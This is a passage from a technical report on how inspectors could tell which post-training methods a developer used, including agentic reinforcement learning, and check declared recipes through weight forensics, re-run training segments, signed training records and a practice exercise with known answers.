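Frontier recipes also use different kinds of training. A classifier fitted only on examples of SFT, DPO and RLVR would not learn to recognise multi-teacher distillation, however many examples it had. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* notes that even released instruction-tuned models go through larger and more varied post-training than the models in its own controlled runs.

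Much of the disagreement is about whether the method causes the contrast or the settings that usually accompany it do. If a low learning rate and a short run produce most of the sparsity, transfer to frontier models depends on their developers making the same choices. Experiments that match these settings across methods would separate the two explanations. They are feasible on small models, and would be better evidence about transfer than another unmatched comparison at 70 billion parameters.

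### A ladder of predictions

In the best available test, researchers would start with small releases and move up in size, writing down their predictions before each step. Several releases could serve as the steps.

| Size | Available lineages | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | OLMo 2 | Cheap reruns to measure ordinary variation |
| 7–8B | Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5 | More base models and different stage orders |
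| 13–16B | OLMo 2, Instella-MoE | A mixture-of-experts model |
| 32B | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 Think | A longer reinforcement learning run |
| 70B | Tülu 3 | The 8B recipe at a larger size |
| 405B | Tülu 3 | The largest model with separate SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3 Base to DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Large-scale reinforcement learning with no SFT stage |

Apertus 1.5 is useful because it comes from neither Ai2 nor AMD. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Reinforcement learning comes before DPO, so a classifier that had learned only the usual order of stages would probably confuse the two.

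Instella-MoE, by Liu and colleagues, provides clean SFT and DPO cases for testing the methods on mixture-of-experts models. Its final stage combines reinforcement learning with distillation, so researchers should decide before testing which answers they would accept for that stage.

A prediction has to be specific enough that a result could prove it wrong. For example, the share of weights that DPO changed in Tülu 3, by the tighter test, fell from 24.0% at 8 billion parameters to 12.4% at 70 billion. If the share keeps falling by the same proportion each time model size doubles, DPO should change about 7% of the weights at 405 billion. Any two points fit a curve like this, so the result at 405 billion would be the first real check on it.

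Researchers could write down a rival prediction based only on the learning rate, number of updates and typical magnitude of the weights. If it were more accurate than the prediction based on model size, that would suggest that the training settings explain the apparent effect of scale. They should also predict the classifier's verdict on each stage, including cases where it should return none.

If researchers adjust the classifier after a failed prediction, they have to test the adjusted version on the next larger model. If it needs adjusting at every step, they have no reason to trust it on a still larger model.

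The ladder has only two lineages above 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 405B and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Even a perfect score on two independent lineages would show only, with 95% confidence, that a method is at least 22% accurate. Tülu 3 would also have been used at smaller sizes, so the 405B version tests whether a method still works on a larger model, but not whether it works on an unfamiliar developer's model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training method is clearly labelled, but outsiders can't rerun the training stage because its data is private.

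Outsiders can't take the last step, from the largest documented open models to closed frontier systems, without the developer's help. The developer could privately test a fixed classifier on its own checkpoints, for which it knows the correct labels. It could also let an outside evaluator run the test under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates.

The open releases all come from organisations that chose to document their training, so error rates measured on them would probably underestimate the errors on models from developers who want to mislead an inspector. Such a developer can choose settings with the test in mind, supply a false starting checkpoint or add training that obscures an earlier stage. Researchers would need separate tests in which one team tries to defeat another team's classifier.

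## Recognising agentic reinforcement learning and checking declared recipes

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a model on multi-step tasks in which it uses tools or acts in an environment, for example by searching the web or editing code. An inspector enforcing a limit on autonomous agents would want to know whether a developer had done this. Evidence of reinforcement learning isn't enough to show it, because developers use the same methods to teach mathematics. SFT alone can also produce a capable agent, so the absence of reinforcement learning doesn't rule one out.

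In an agentic run, the model writes a query or command, a tool returns some text, and the model continues. A checker or judge then scores the attempt. Leaving out clipping, the update typically has the form

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens a tool returned. Without tools, every $m_t$ is 1 and the formula describes ordinary RLVR. Any trace specific to agents would therefore have to come from the tasks, the tools or the length of the attempts.

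Public labels offer few examples of agentic reinforcement learning. The main comparison by Zhu and colleagues includes 12 models trained with reinforcement learning, labelled as mathematics, code, or mixtures that add science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 cover similar domains. A classifier could therefore label all of these models correctly without having been tested on an agent.

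### Open releases of trained agents

Ai2's DR Tulu models are research agents that search for sources, read them and write an answer. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) introduced the original 8-billion-parameter model. The model card for *DR Tulu SFT 8B* describes SFT from Qwen3-8B on a public dataset. According to Ai2's *DR Tulu* code repository, the later reinforcement learning stage used GRPO, with rewards based on rubrics (lists of grading criteria) that changed as the model did.

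SFT accounted for most of the improvement of Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* over Qwen3-8B. According to the model card, Qwen3-8B averaged 38.6 on seven benchmarks when it used Ai2's search tools. The average rose to 56.0 after SFT and to 63.7 after reinforcement learning. Ai2 also published checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run up to step 4,000, although some are missing.

DR Tulu 2, released on 1 December 2026, has no SFT stage of its own. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues report training the 4-billion-parameter model from Qwen3.5-4B using only reinforcement learning. They built three simulated search environments, each with a local collection of documents, training questions and a verifier for each question. According to Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model card, the model trained on general web questions first, then science, then finance. Its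 average over ten research benchmarks rose from 30.8 to 49.3.

Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* says the agents earned rewards for the quality of their answers and could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt. Ai2 released the final weights, the training software and the simulated environments. Its list of released materials doesn't include checkpoints saved between training in one environment and the next, so an outsider who subtracts the starting weights from the final weights gets the combined effect of all three environments.

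DR Tulu 2 started from Qwen3.5-4B, which could already do some of this research and whose own post-training may have included agent tasks. DR Tulu 2 is therefore a labelled example of more agent training, but probably not of a model's first agent training. Local Model Watch lists its weights as 32-bit, but the 8.5-gigabyte file is about the size of 4.5 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, so the format needs checking.

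SERA, the first of Ai2's Open Coding Agents, by contrast, learned to work on software repositories using "only supervised finetuning" on synthetic records of coding sessions. *Open Coding Agents* reports that the 32-billion-parameter version solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It matched an open reinforcement learning system at one twenty-sixth of the cost. A rule that restricted only reinforcement learning would not cover SERA, however well it worked as an agent.

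Another pair of agents comes from outside Ai2. *DR-Venus-4B-SFT* is a research agent trained on open records of other agents' searches, which its developers first cleaned and filtered for correctness. The matching reinforcement learning checkpoint, inclusionAI's *DR-Venus-4B-RL*, is also public.

| Agent | Starting model | Training | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERA 8B | Qwen3-8B | SFT | Coding |
| DR Tulu SFT 8B | Qwen3-8B | SFT | Research |
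| DR Tulu 8B | DR Tulu SFT 8B | GRPO | Research |
| DR-Venus-4B-SFT | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | SFT | Research |
| DR-Venus-4B-RL | DR-Venus-4B-SFT | Reinforcement learning | Research |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning in three environments | Research |

The three agents descended from Qwen3-8B are especially useful together. If a proposed sign of agentic reinforcement learning also appears in SERA 8B or DR Tulu SFT 8B, it isn't specific to reinforcement learning. One confound is that SERA's example sessions were written by a teacher model, GLM-4.6 (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, *SERA 8B*), so SERA's behaviour could come partly from any reinforcement learning used to train GLM-4.6.

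### Traces of agent training

As of December 2026, no published method appears to distinguish agentic reinforcement learning from other reinforcement learning by examining a model's weights. Doing so will probably be difficult, because Zhu and colleagues describe the weight changes from ordinary RLVR as "largely invariant to datasets and RL recipes". If that extends to agent tasks, an agent and a mathematics model trained from the same checkpoint should show similar changes in their singular values and similar rotations of their leading directions.

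Update sparsity already fails to separate mathematics from code, two simpler kinds of task. Zhu and colleagues compared three GRPO models trained from the same starting checkpoint. Training left 53.8% of the weights unchanged in the mathematics model, and 45.5% and 52.5% in the two code models. The code models differ from each other by 7.0 percentage points, but the mathematics model differs from the nearer code model by only 1.3.

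Activations may be more informative about the task. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. They trained crosscoders on both models' activations. Most of these crosscoders had some features reserved for each model and the rest shared by both.

The features reserved for the trained model included several that respond to tool use. The most influential one responds to formatting, such as the markers around a tool call. When the researchers artificially strengthened this feature, the share of prompts on which the trained model named a suitable tool rose by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82, 40 prompts). They selected this as the best result from many settings and did not repeat the test on new prompts.

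An investigator could misread these features as a signature of reinforcement learning. The crosscoder reserves some features for the trained model by design, so finding them is not evidence of such training. The reserved features formed a separate cluster in a map of the dictionary, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder, which reserves none, the features most specific to the trained model were mixed in with the rest.

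The ability to use tools wasn't confined to the reserved features either. Passing the original model's activations through the crosscoders, without any training, raised the rate at which it named a suitable tool from 0% to an average of 6.8%, though it never produced the correct call format. Shportko and colleagues caution that the original model may already have been able to use tools, since they didn't search for the prompt most likely to show this.

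The study covers one pair of models and one task, and includes no version trained by SFT. SFT on recorded tool calls would teach the same markers, so it would probably produce similar features. Training crosscoders on the three Qwen3-8B agents would test this. For now, features like these could help show that a model learned a particular tool format, but not how it learned it.

Behavioural tests have a similar limit. An inspector can give a model tools and see whether it completes long tasks, but SERA, which was trained without reinforcement learning, would pass such a test. A test could also miss a trained agent if it runs the agent in unfamiliar software. According to its model card, *DR Tulu SFT 8B* won't work well outside the tool-use software it was trained with.

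Chen and colleagues found that their agent searched more persistently after training with a weaker search tool than with a stronger one. The number of searches a model makes therefore reflects its training environment as well as the amount of training, which makes persistence hard to interpret.

### Re-running parts of a declared recipe

Checking a declared recipe is easier if the developer provides a training transcript, meaning a log of the data, settings and random seeds for every step, with checkpoints saved along the way. An inspector should first confirm that the last checkpoint in the transcript is identical to the released model. This requires no classifier, and a mismatch would be strong evidence that the transcript is incomplete. The inspector can then repeat the training from some of the saved checkpoints and compare each result with the next checkpoint.

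The published bfloat16 weights aren't enough for a re-run, because they omit the small updates held in the 32-bit master copy. The developer also has to supply that copy and the optimizer's running averages.

Even an honestly declared segment may not reproduce exactly on a different type of GPU, so the inspector has to allow some difference. The inspector can set the limit by repeating known segments on the same hardware. If the limit is too high, the inspector would miss light reinforcement learning, which changes the weights very little.

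Random sampling works best against a violation spread over many segments. Suppose a transcript has 100 segments and the inspector re-runs ten at random. The inspector will miss every false segment 33% of the time if ten are false, and 90% of the time if only one is. A developer could exploit this by training the model elsewhere and inserting the resulting weights in a single segment. That segment would probably show an unusually large change for its recorded data, so the inspector should re-run the segments with the largest changes as well as a random sample.

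### Signed training records

A developer could also write a false transcript after training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a record that is hard to forge because software creates and signs it during training. For each update, the record contains compact fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. Each entry depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry invalidates the record. The system reruns a random sample of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure.

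Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the method records only a projection of each weight matrix:

$$R=WQ,\qquad Q^\top Q=I$$

Here $W$ is the weight matrix and $Q$ has a small number $l$ of random columns. The software hashes $R$, which turns it into a short code that changes if $R$ changes. An alteration $\Delta W$ goes undetected only if $\Delta W\,Q=0$. With random $Q$, this requires at least $l+1$ changed weights in every altered row. For a matrix 2,048 columns wide and a projection 1% as wide, the minimum is 22. The fingerprint therefore detects any change to just a few weights, and repeating a step can catch larger changes.

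Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their largest run took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as normal training. Cryptographic proofs of every step require less trust but are far slower. One method they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. Another approach is to look for signs that a model has temporarily memorised its declared data, but this can't rule out additional, undeclared data.

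If the system checks each update with probability $p$, the chance that it checks none of $k$ false updates is $(1-p)^k$. At $p=1\%$, a hidden stage of 300 false updates would go undetected about 5% of the time, while a single false update would go undetected 99% of the time.

The practical version also assumes that the developer, who controls the training code, memory and storage, cannot copy or imitate a disguised program that signs the records. A government trying to evade a treaty might be able to. The design allows a cryptographic substitute for the program, but this takes more computation. Sealed AI chips like those Petrie and colleagues propose might also protect the program.

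Liu and Sharma mainly want to certify which data a developer used, and their public certificate does not disclose the training technique. An inspector checking the method would need the developer to disclose the update procedure, and could then use the hash in the certificate to check that this procedure is the one that ran. The inspector also needs a trustworthy starting model, because a valid record of SFT does not show whether reinforcement learning took place before the record began.

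### When the model writes its own training data

Because the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, an inspector has to verify where the recorded answers and rewards came from, as well as the updates. Re-running an update can show that the weights changed correctly given those answers and rewards, but not that the model wrote the answers or that the checker awarded the rewards.

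Regenerating the answers is unlikely to work for long agent tasks. If tiny numerical differences change one token in 10,000, a 50,000-token attempt has less than a 1% chance of matching exactly. One changed word in a search query can also return different documents and alter everything that follows.

Live web search makes this worse because its results change over time. The simulated environments for DR Tulu 2 avoid that problem by using stored documents. Chen and colleagues report that agents trained in simulation averaged 38.2% accuracy on the live web, compared with 35.4% for agents trained on the live web. The original DR Tulu used changing rubrics, so the developer would also have to save the version used to score each answer.

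Instead of regenerating an answer, an inspector can measure how plausible it is that a given checkpoint wrote it. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-probability that the checkpoint assigns to the recorded token at position $t$. Let $H_t$ be the entropy of its predictions there, which is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the tokens it might have chosen, and let $s_t^2$ be the variance of the log-probability. Then calculate

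$$Z=\frac{\sum_t(\ell_t+H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}}$$

The sums cover only tokens the model is supposed to have written, not text returned by tools. If the checkpoint sampled the text, $Z$ should average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose another model wrote 10,000 tokens whose log-probabilities average 0.1 lower than expected, and each $s_t$ is 0.8. Then $Z$ is −12.5, far outside the normal range.

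This calculation requires the exact sampling settings and the version of the weights that generated each answer, which in a large run may be several updates old. It also can't detect every kind of selection. For example, a developer could sample thousands of genuine answers and record only those that served an undisclosed purpose. To prevent this, the developer could commit to the prompts and random seeds in advance and log every attempt, including failures. The inspector could then repeat the scoring on a sample of the logged attempts.

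The same calculation could help check a declaration of "SFT only". If $Z$, calculated with the starting checkpoint, is near zero for the SFT answers, the model may have written them. The developer might then have used expert iteration, which researchers often class as reinforcement learning. A signed record would correctly show an SFT loss on a fixed dataset, but it would not reveal expert iteration unless it also covered how the developer made the dataset.

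### A rehearsal with known answers

A staged open release would let inspectors practise on cases with known answers. An organiser would prepare a set of models with declared recipes, some true and some false, and inspectors would try to identify the false recipes. The DR Tulu 8B lineage suits this well because its starting model, SFT checkpoint and many of its reinforcement learning checkpoints are public. Its missing checkpoints are useful too, because inspectors have to decide whether a gap in the records is suspicious.

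The public checkpoints should be used only for practice, because investigators could recognise them by comparing files. For the real test, the organiser would rerun the published recipes with new seeds and keep the results private.

| Training | Declared recipe | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on recorded research sessions | SFT only | Consistent |
| The same SFT, then agentic reinforcement learning | SFT only | A stage is hidden |
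| The same SFT, then agentic reinforcement learning | SFT, then RLVR on mathematics | The task is misdescribed |
| SFT on recorded coding sessions | SFT only | Consistent |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | SFT on another model's answers | The data source is misdescribed |

Some of the hidden stages should be short, because a small amount of training could matter to an inspector and still leave little trace. Ai2 found that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new kind of research task. The DR Tulu 2 environments make such runs more affordable, since search fees were $17.52 in simulation compared with $4,548 on the live web.

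Investigators would work in rounds, committing to a verdict on every case after each round, with "no verdict" as an option. They would first receive only the starting and finished weights, then the intermediate checkpoints, and finally the full transcript. Comparing the verdicts across rounds would show how much each kind of evidence adds. The organiser should also include transcripts with inserted weights or altered rewards, because a rehearsal with only genuine transcripts would make transcript checks look better than they are. All these cases could come from one or two starting models, so the rehearsal would be a better test of the inspection procedure than of error rates for other lineages.

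### Forensic results beside records

How much weight a forensic flag deserves depends on how much more likely a false declaration is to trigger it than a true one. For a classifier that catches 90% of false declarations but has been tested on only seven independent negatives, that ratio could be as low as about 2.6. If 1% of declarations that passed a records check were false, a flag would raise the probability that the flagged developer's declaration was false to about 2.5%.

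Even a flag that weak can guide the inspection. If the weight difference between two saved checkpoints looks unusual, the inspector can re-run the training segment between them first.

A clean forensic result should count for even less when the records check fails. If a segment doesn't reproduce within the agreed limit, the developer needs to explain why, whatever the classifier's result. If the records are missing, a clean result can't establish that the developer avoided reinforcement learning, because existing measurements can miss light training. For agentic reinforcement learning, an inspector would have to rely on records of the tasks and tools, since no validated test can yet identify it from the weights.
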